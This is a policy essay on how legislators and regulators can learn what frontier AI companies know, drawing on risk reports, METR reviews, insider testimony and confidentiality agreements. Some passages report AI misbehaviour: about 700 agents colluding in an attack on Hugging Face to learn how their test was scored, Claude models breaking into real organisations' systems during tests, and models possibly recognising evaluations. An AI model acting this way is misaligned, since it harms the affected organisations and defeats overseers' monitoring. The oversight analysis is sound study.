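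Schiff and Schiff's experiment counted clicks, registrations and attendance, but didn't test what anyone knew afterwards. It therefore doesn't show that stories help legislators get up to speed quickly, as they suggest. A moving story about a wrongful arrest may draw a legislator to a webinar without teaching them anything about why the software failed.

Whether the information then affects what legislators do may depend on who brings it. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this in a southern state with bills about veterans. A citizen advocate and a legislative staffer gave the same information, face to face, to randomly chosen legislators. Legislators cosponsored a bill 16.3% of the time without a briefing, 13.5% when assigned to the advocate and 26.7% when assigned to the staffer. Much of the staffer's lead was due to chance differences in which bills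 came up, and after adjusting for that the effect was about 4 percentage points. In three further experiments, professional lobbyists emailed legislators in a northern state about education funding, and the emails had no effect.

The comparison involves one advocate and one staffer, so personality might explain part of the result. Like signing ControlAI's statement, cosponsoring a bill is not a test of knowledge. If the result carries over to AI, a former lab employee who works for a legislature might persuade people with facts that they would discount from the same person at a campaign group or a company. ControlAI's signatures are some evidence against this, since outsiders collected them, but there was no control group.

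### Which gap is largest

It is more useful to measure each gap in policymakers' knowledge against what their job requires than against everything there is to know. By the second measure, everyone's largest gap is knowledge of frontier AI.

Legislators' largest gap is probably in their knowledge of current AI capabilities. They often lack basic concepts too, but the few that matter most for a vote change little and can be covered in one good briefing. A briefing on what models can do needs repeating within months. Not knowing current capabilities also keeps legislators from filling the other gaps, because a member who thinks AI is only useful for things like recipes has no reason to spend an afternoon learning about it. The capabilities gap may be closing in Washington. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 House subcommittee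 roundtable where members worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and about a model refusing military action on moral grounds. However, members who attend a discussion of AI may know more about it than their colleagues.

Legislators mostly don't need knowledge of frontier AI until something goes wrong. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response. Someone in his office then has to judge whether the answers are complete.

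Staff usually turn a policymaker's vague wish into clauses, so they need to understand both AI concepts and current capabilities in more depth than their bosses do. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer (*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*) that congressional staff come to him knowing only that the boss "wants to do something on AI". Time may be what they lack most. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024), a general survey of 138 senior congressional staffers, found that 81% felt overwhelmed by their jobs. Wilson (2026) has asked Congress for a six-person team to train its offices in AI. Congress has about 12,000 aides (Institute for Family Studies, *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026), so there would be one trainer for about every 2,000 aides.

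There are figures on civil servants' use of AI and an unflattering opinion from MPs, but no measurement of what civil servants know, so any ranking of their knowledge gaps has to be based on what their work requires. An official who buys software for a department needs to know what current products can do. An official who supervises a frontier company has to judge whether its account of a training run or a safety test is believable, and a lack of frontier knowledge probably does the most harm in that job. Staff at government testing bodies have presumably filled most of the other two gaps.

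### Borrowing other people's knowledge

Another view is that legislators don't need this knowledge themselves, provided they can call on people who have it. They vote on medicines and aircraft without being pharmacologists or engineers. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in Transformer that representatives are supposed to come from varied backgrounds, and that the remedy for gaps in their expertise is better support staff. Congress once had such staff for technology at its Office of Technology Assessment, which was created in 1972 and produced some 750 reports in 23 years. The office had a board with equal numbers from both parties, and cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it. Since 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had a science and technology team that does some of the same work. The team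 now has more than 100 staff.

The experiments give this view some support. In Camp and colleagues' four experiments, information had an effect only when it came from a staffer who worked for a group of legislators. Not every member needs a briefing. Adam Zelizer, who briefed about 75 state legislators for his research, concluded that other legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues, according to the Niskanen Center. Expert witnesses may also help. Jacobson and colleagues describe two AI bills in Colorado. No academics testified on the first, about insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. Six testified for the second, about facial recognition, and it won more Republican support. The bills differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

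The main thing policymakers lack is access to neutral experts. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, 81% of senior congressional staffers in 2016 called high-quality, nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. Things seem to have improved since. Goldschmidt found that the share who were very satisfied rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, but only 5% of those invited to the 2023 survey completed it, and the questions weren't about AI.

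Companies are eager to advise legislators who lack knowledge of AI. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, and several of the parliamentarians García Martínez met said that tech firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. Legislators also disagree about whom to consult. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to on AI. Legislators who rely on advisers therefore need enough knowledge of their own to tell when an adviser is promoting their own interests.

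Support offices would also close only some of the gaps. Germany still has a parliamentary technology office, which published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. Six months is quick for a parliament and fast enough for explaining concepts, but a study that took that long now would describe models that companies had already replaced. Kosar doesn't expect such offices to attract people at the cutting edge of AI, only people who know far more than the average legislator. They could teach Congress what a training run is and, if they worked fast, what the latest models can do. Congress would still have to ask the companies, or people who have recently left them, what the companies are doing now.

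## Documents: what AI companies publish and what unpublished evidence adds

AI companies publish some of what they are doing now. A system card accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it, what it could do and which safeguards it has. In a risk report, a company assesses its models together, including ones it hasn't released, and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. Anyone can download these documents, so a legislator's aide with a free week could in principle learn a lot without knowing anybody at the company.

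### Reading one risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August 2026 is a good document to try this on, because journalists, bloggers and an outside evaluator have all gone through it and said what they found. It runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models up to mid-July. Sorted by the five parts of frontier knowledge, it offers roughly this:

| Part of frontier knowledge | What the report discloses | What a reader still lacks |
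|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Several mistakes that Anthropic made in training | The recipe: data, model size, settings, and which experiments failed |
| Results of unreleased models | The existence of an internal "Model 2", which the risk ratings take into account | Most of the evidence on how much the models speed up Anthropic's own research |
| Running evaluations | Which tests the models have outgrown, and how Anthropic monitors its models in-house | Some examples that bear on how well the monitoring works |
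| Plans for the next models | That Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2 | What it will train next, and how |
| How the company decides | The review a model goes through before staff use it, and changes to the company's risk thresholds | How a disputed decision went, and who could have stopped it |

Anthropic's report discloses a model that the company could have left out. Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's top-of-the-line Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also raises Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

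Much of the most useful material is about things that went wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the lapses Anthropic admits to in its report. These include training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and, in one case, letting agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that most journalists missed the worst lapse. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block conversations about making biological weapons, but for eleven months they didn't run on its contractors' chats. Finding this lapse in the report took patience but no knowledge of machine learning. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, points out that Anthropic's own staff had access to everything and hadn't noticed it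 earlier.

An outsider can also inspect the reasoning. Anthropic claims that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have escaped its notice, and it gives four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a look at how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. Taken alone, each line supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support more, provided they are independent. Suppose each one cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. Four independent lines would cut the odds to

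$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{81}$$

but four lines that all rest on the same assumption might do little better than one third. The report's own list of limitations contains a candidate for such an assumption, since it concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the tests of the finished models are worth less, and so perhaps is the experience with earlier ones.

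Anyone who has taken a statistics course could raise this problem. Settling it requires knowing how much each line depended on tests that a model could have recognised, which readers of the public version can't find out.

### Disclosure across the industry

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the broadest measurement of what companies disclose. It scores developers on 100 items, such as whether they say where their training data came from. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

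The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because in 2025 the researchers changed some of the items and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. xAI scored only 14. The best score, 95, went to IBM, which doesn't build frontier models. Most of the big American frontier developers scored in the middle. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list if it wants to, but IBM has much less to lose from helping a rival than the frontier developers do.

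Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks arrives. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to harm.

Part of that delay is avoidable, because the companies have some of the evidence long before anyone else. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers pass safety-critical information to governments, other developers and civil society, so that policymakers could at least write rules for the systems that exist. But companies can only report what they know, and even with full access to a model they may not know how dangerous it is. Bengio and colleagues also note that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards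 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### The models nobody outside can use

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) makes the strongest claim about what outsiders miss, and concludes that policymakers are "flying blind". A new model spends months inside the company before release, which is partly good because the company is testing it. But once models can do the work of engineers and researchers, a company has a growing reason to keep the best ones for itself, because selling access would help its competitors catch up. Outsiders would then see the least of the most capable systems. These systems are worth stealing, and they may misbehave while they have access to the company's code and their successors' training.

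Its proposed remedies are fairly modest. The American government should require companies to disclose their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models before release, should start testing earlier in development. The months before release could also serve as a buffer. For example, security firms could use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get anything similar.

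The essay came out in August 2025, and the attack on Hugging Face the following year confirmed its central worry about internal models. But "flying blind" was an exaggeration even in 2025. The essay opens with an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in mathematics, which people knew about because OpenAI had announced it. A year later Anthropic was publishing risk ratings that covered Model 2. Outsiders often know that an internal model exists and something impressive it has done, but lack the details they need to judge it.

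The proposal also has a tension that the essay doesn't resolve. If internal models are valuable enough to steal, a detailed public description of them helps rivals and thieves. The obvious solution is to give the details to a few people who promise to keep them confidential, which several companies have now tried.

### What changed when METR read the private version

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has more experience of this than any other outsider. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR has since reviewed unpublished versions of Anthropic's risk reports, and its reviews give some idea of how much the withheld text matters.

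The unpublished evidence behind METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) consisted of five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions. Other cuts are harder for outsiders to assess. The contents page of one earlier Anthropic risk report lists an appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell even its subject. Anthropic says it makes such cuts when the text would make misuse easier, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic decides how much benefit is enough, though it asks the reviewers who see the full text whether they agree.

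The clearest comparison comes from October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the August report. They did not have the wider access that METR staff got later. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July was low, but their reasons differed. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This matters for policy, since a risk that is low mostly because the models aren't capable enough will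 rise as they improve.

The withheld text changed their view of one thing in particular. It contained examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a diligent reader of the public version could have reached the same overall rating as METR and still been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards. (It would be a better experiment if a second team had rated the public version first. As it is, METR's staff had to judge for themselves what they would have thought without the examples.)

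### Just under two

Research speed is a second case where the public and private versions differ. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

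The public sentence was true, but it was also consistent with a figure of 1.3. The difference between 1.3 and 1.97 would matter a great deal to an official planning for AI that builds its own successors. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

By then METR had much better access, including extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had been harsher about the previous edition, finding that it didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was "very low".

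A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the pace of progress that autumn. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably sped up about twofold. The public can't check this judgment. The assessment says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR was able to disclose that the evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

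Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it as a whole. Someone who leaves Anthropic for a government job would bring that uncertainty along with the facts.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack by examining raw records instead of a company's argument. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

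Without those records, nobody outside could have established that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact, or that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' reasoning also suggested that they mainly wanted to understand how their test was automatically scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers. That distinction matters for preventing a repeat, and it wouldn't appear in a log of which computers they had broken into.

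Fuller data and time with OpenAI's staff also mattered. The investigators repeatedly read a label in the agents' messages and took it for the name of a project phase. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. The laser builders had much the same trouble with a correct circuit diagram.

METR also faced considerable limits. OpenAI set the dates and questions in scope, and excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to its own infrastructure. It let METR publish only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over a hundred. The transcripts were so long that METR had to give most of the reading to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", and it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. A government office that received the same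 files would need a similar budget to read them.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks future investigators should be able to go further, by tracing misbehaviour to the training runs that reinforced it and judging whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months.

Outside scrutiny can also turn up things the company didn't know. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Until August,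 an employee could have honestly told a regulator that there had been three incidents and been wrong. Employees' knowledge of a large company is limited by what the company has looked for and found, and any one employee knows only a small part of that.

### How far to trust the go-between

All of this assumes that METR's judgement is worth having. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has, and it isn't independent. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself.

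METR doesn't take payment for these assessments, and its findings have been unflattering. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to tell the public that a company's monitoring looks worse from inside. But the worry about authority is right, because METR has to consider whether companies will invite it back, as an inspector with a legal right of entry would not. In its report on OpenAI, METR says it was conscious that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims.

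The social ties may also be hard to avoid. The people best able to evaluate frontier models learned to do it alongside other evaluators, many of whom work for the companies. A government that insisted on evaluators with no such ties might end up with people who have never run a serious test.

### What governments now receive

Several rules now bring inside information to governments directly, and they cover different parts of it.

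California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This last duty is the closest American law comes to what *The Hidden AI Frontier* recommended, though the office receives only summaries, and the companies write them. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

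The European Commission can demand much more detail under the powers it gained in August 2026. Providers must also notify it about the compute threshold, which gives it a hint of their plans. By mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption exempts such testing from the law. If they are right, the Commission's powers are weakest for models that have not yet been released.

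American federal officials get the model itself. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) questions whether the framework is voluntary in practice, since the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Testers can learn little from a month with a model about how the company trained it or what will come after it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

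In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun working on company hardware with nearly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would place evaluators inside every frontier lab, require risk assessments, and give the government power to block risky training.

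Unlike bank supervisors, who answer to the state, METR's six staff answer to METR. For now, a government learns from them roughly what the public does, with the same redactions. Amodei's proposed law could change that, depending on who employs the evaluators and who may read their reports.

### Would a textbook be enough to read it?

General technical literacy is enough to understand some of this material. The best example is the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version and 1.97 in the private one. Readers who have never trained a model can see that the public sentence left out something important, provided they have the private version and are in the habit of comparing the two. An official with textbook literacy and a legal right to the full text could also ask why a risk rating had moved from "very low" to "low", or notice that a company's best tests were no longer adequate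 and it was relying on less rigorous evidence. Incident reports are mostly readable as well, since they concern what happened, when, and to whom.

The monitoring examples are harder to judge. Every monitoring system misses things, so a list of failures means little to someone who doesn't know how many a competent company would have. METR's staff could compare Anthropic with other developers they had worked with. An official who had read only textbooks might be shocked by ordinary lapses or reassured by a tidy table.

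Even the specialists disagreed about how to interpret the evidence on research speed. A textbook would help an official understand why. Someone who had recently done the research might be better able to judge which explanation was likelier, but they might also be inclined to believe their former colleagues.

The documents with the least detail may be the hardest to use. METR had the full report and later the data behind it, but California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, gets a short summary of a company's opinion about its own internal models. To learn more, someone there has to guess what the company would have had to leave out, and ask for it.

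## Testimony: what people inside AI companies know and what they can bring out

Someone who had worked at the company would have to guess less. Buck Shlegeris (2026) tries to quantify that advantage in *How useful is the information you get*. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, the safety organisation that joined METR's investigation at OpenAI. He has friends at AI companies but does not work at one.

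He imagines two ways of learning more. One is a crystal ball that shows him today everything he would otherwise know $n$ months from now, including rumours. The other is a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information that normally comes with it. He asks how large $n$ would have to be for him to value the two equally, counting only information that helps make AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months, and the company staff he asked gave a similar figure.

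Shlegeris thinks the information he would get as an employee and the information he would get from the crystal ball are worth about the same to him. This doesn't mean that secrets come out after ten weeks, since employees learn some things that outsiders never will. The crystal ball, in turn, would also show news from every rival company. He leaves out other benefits of the job, such as using the newest models for research.

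### Safety practice, capabilities and algorithms

According to Shlegeris, employees' most important advantage is knowing how companies make their models safe. They know which techniques their company uses to align its current models, what tends to go wrong, and how it prevents misuse. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, because companies have published very little about how they do it. He would also like to know how companies combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable, since this affects how likely a model is to scheme.

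He also includes here the company's people, and whether they would make good decisions under pressure if they saw evidence of misalignment. Outsiders find this hard to judge even though it isn't really secret, and what they learn about one company may not be true of another.

Some employees told Shlegeris that inside information had moderately changed their views on misalignment risk, while others said it had made little difference. METR's October review of Anthropic fits both accounts, because the withheld text changed the reviewers' view of the monitoring but not their overall rating.

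Replying to Shlegeris, one commenter wondered why companies would guard character training, since it seems less commercially sensitive than methods that improve capabilities. Another thought it was already fairly open, because OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave and Anthropic has written about its models' personas. But a specification describes the result a company wants, and Shlegeris was complaining that outsiders know little about the training that produces it. The second commenter also cited an open implementation that Anthropic worked on, which is a better counterexample if it resembles what the company does with its own models.

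Knowledge of model capabilities comes second. Employees once knew what a model could do long before the public did, about seven months in the case of GPT-4, but competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing. Employees also get surprised, and ChatGPT's success seems to have astonished even the people who built it.

In May 2026, Shlegeris expected this head start to shrink further in the near term. He also thought it could grow again if one company pulled so far ahead that it faced little pressure to release its best model. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed the unreleased Model 2, so the 2.5-month figure may already be too low, at least for capabilities.

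He considers secret algorithms and architectures the least important area. He argues that companies have few such secrets, because models with downloadable weights aren't far behind the closed ones, despite less compute and worse data. He also argues that the secrets companies do have rarely matter for safety, and he thinks none of the publicly known architecture changes since GPT-1 is important for understanding alignment. There are exceptions, such as reinforcement learning on a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), which OpenAI was secretive about at first.

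The weaker step in the argument is the inference that companies have few secrets because open models are close behind theirs. One commenter, who believed that companies had kept many trade secrets, couldn't reconcile this belief with the small gap and suggested that distillation might explain it. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs, which can bring the weaker model close to the stronger one without revealing the stronger one's training methods. Shlegeris concedes in a footnote that the gap in algorithms is therefore larger than the gap in capabilities. Another commenter thought that open models lag further behind outside coding and agentic tasks, but agreed that companies have little "secret sauce" and attributed their lead mostly to compute.

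Secret algorithms hardly matter to a safety researcher if they have no bearing on safety, but an official who wants to know how fast a foreign competitor could catch up would care a great deal about them. The ranking therefore depends on what the information is for.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

Shlegeris says he isn't very sure of the figure and would like someone to do a proper survey. The staff he asked were presumably people he already knew, and he doesn't say how many he asked. As an outsider, he also has some reason to hope that outsiders don't miss much, and he concludes that he knows enough to make reasonable decisions. The employees have less reason to hope this, so their agreement is mildly reassuring.

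The estimate is for an employee of one company, who has to wait for news about other companies as outsiders do, although some companies are good at tracking rumours about their rivals. Companies also restrict what their own staff can see. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between someone like him and the chief executive, which could still leave a lot that the employee doesn't know.

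The amount of progress made in a month can also change. If the whole field began to move twice as fast, it would make as much progress in 2.5 months as it now makes in five. Shlegeris expects inside information to matter most during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, and thinks companies might be most secretive then.

Some of the replies suggest that the thought experiment undervalues the job. One commenter said that reading all of a company's internal information is less useful than running your own experiments or questioning the people who ran them, which is consistent with the laser builders' experience. Another reported that people inside a company think about and work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and that what they work on is a much better guide than Twitter posts.

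A job at an AI company can also make someone understand less about AI. One reply to Shlegeris warned that employees who are sure their company has the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it. They might keep that habit after they leave.

### An official with no friends in the companies

Shlegeris is unusually well placed to learn what AI companies are doing. He reads the published research, hears the rumours and talks to company researchers all the time, and few officials do any of these things. Most of the researchers tell him only what their employer would approve of, but some have volunteered what seemed to be important proprietary information.

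Suppose an official learns everything Shlegeris does, but $L$ months later. A job at an AI company would bring both of them to the same point, so the official gains more from it:

$$n_{\text{official}} = L + 2.5$$

If the lag were six months (an invented figure), the job would be as useful to the official as being able to see eight and a half months into the future. For someone who never reads the papers, much of the information would never arrive, and the number could be far larger.

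But only the 2.5 months are inside information that Shlegeris lacks. The official could close most of the six-month lag by hiring someone who reads the research, tries the new models and talks to the people who build them, even if that person has never worked at an AI company. However, a professor with no friends in the industry would miss the gossip, and so might anyone employed by an agency that can fine the companies.

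California offers a small example of this kind of hiring. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists a co-author who has since moved from Oxford University to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Someone who has helped write a guide to frontier-AI reporting is well placed to notice when a summary lacks detail, but less well placed to know what it leaves out.

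The formula assumes that the official would find the same information useful, which is doubtful. Details of how a company mixes safety training with reinforcement learning would mean little to most legislators. A regulator might care more than Shlegeris does about who inside the company can stop a release. The job would therefore be worth less than the formula suggests for some officials and more for others.

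### What former employees bring

Academics cannot supply specific facts about a company's plans. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former research head, Bob McGrew, recalls that while his team was training o1, an early reasoning model, they wanted it to use tools as part of its reasoning. This was difficult and took six months to build and release. An official who had known of the plan at the time could have prepared for models that act as well as think, though the information is now only of historical interest. McGrew calls the idea "pretty obvious", so a good engineer elsewhere might have guessed it, but would have had trouble guessing when it would work.

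Practical skill lasts longer, and governments can find more of it elsewhere. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked on scaling laws with DeepMind's chief scientist and helped test OpenAI's code models for misalignment before release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. But in a June 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she said it wasn't clear that inside access makes research faster, because companies' security rules get in the way and researchers can often work more quickly with open models on their own hardware. She cited Redwood, describing it as two people who produced a lot compared with everyone else in the field.

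Barnes's view is credible for many kinds of experiment, though it is also convenient for her, because she wants more safety researchers to work outside the companies and METR needs to hire them. An academic who studies open models can learn to design a good test, and an engineer who has trained large models at another firm can often tell when a run has gone wrong. Neither is likely to have worked at the very largest scale, because so few organisations can pay for it.

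Skilled evaluators also need information from the company, wherever they learned the skill. One example, which Barnes mentioned, is the software that lets a model act as an agent. If evaluators don't know which version the developer trained the model to use, they may not bring out the model's full capabilities. A former employee might remember how the company set this up for an older model, but would have to ask about the new one.

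Judging which of a company's claims are plausible is a different skill from running tests. The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested reasons why companies might not give METR better access, such as confidentiality and the demands on their staff. Barnes wasn't persuaded by the confidentiality argument, because METR had asked only for information that companies don't restrict internally, and telling three more people an anonymised version of something a thousand employees already know adds little risk. She was more sympathetic about technical trouble, because systems do keep breaking before a release, but she thought the company could still delay the release until its evaluators had spent enough time with a stable version.

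Someone without her background might have accepted both excuses or neither. An engineer who has launched other large software products would probably judge the second one correctly. Such substitutes for an insider are less good at judging claims about safety. An academic can often tell whether a result is scientifically possible, but only someone who has seen several companies' tests, or at least one company's from inside, can tell whether the result is normal.

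Former employees may also know how a company makes decisions. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, left in October 2024, and now runs an institute that campaigns for independent audits. He told Fortune (2026) that companies were working out the norms for outside scrutiny on their own. The Decoder's fuller version of the quotation includes the sentence "They kind of write their own rules".

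Anyone who looked up the law in 2024 could have found that it barely constrained AI companies, but Brundage could confirm from experience that nothing else was forcing them to bring in outside experts. His institute wants auditors to examine whole organisations instead of individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). People who have spent years advising a company's leaders may well see the need for this, even if they have never trained a model.

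Barnes told 80,000 Hours that many of her colleagues at OpenAI, if someone asked them the right series of questions, would put the chance that their work led to human extinction at 10% or 20%, but "it just wasn't really connecting". That is harder to observe from outside, though this is one person's recollection of a company that has since grown and changed. A sociologist with years of access, as Collins had among the physicists, could probably have found the same thing, but AI companies haven't been eager to host one.

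Contacts are perhaps the easiest thing for alumni to bring, and Shlegeris's example shows that outsiders can acquire them too. Such contacts depend on insiders being willing to talk. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reported that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

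*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written by two whistleblower advocates and a former frontier lab employee, points out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the three researchers, because OpenAI hasn't published the details. Either way, employees who read about the firings may hesitate to answer a former colleague's questions, especially if that colleague now works for a regulator.

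### What they have signed

Employees normally sign confidentiality agreements, which still bind them after they leave. Some companies have also used non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism and caused a bigger scandal than the confidentiality agreements did.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after media coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they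 protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signatories feared weren't illegal.

Barnes had signed OpenAI's agreement when she left. She wrote in comments on an online forum that she had assumed the agreement couldn't cover true or reasonable criticism, and that lawyers later told her it was probably unenforceable. OpenAI then emailed to say it would release her from the non-disparagement clause. The email left some doubt, because the agreement required changes to be in writing and signed by both sides.

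She wrote that the threat of losing money never affected her decisions, but that having signed the agreement probably did, because she wanted companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with confidential information. Anyone who evaluates frontier models for a living has the same incentive, whether or not they once worked for a developer.

Barnes thinks confidentiality agreements suppress safety criticism more than non-disparagement clauses do. If a criticism rests on something the person saw inside the company, the confidentiality agreement already forbids it, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. She ranks companies' informal power next. A company can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. The last factor is many researchers' wish to be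 neutral experts rather than campaigners.

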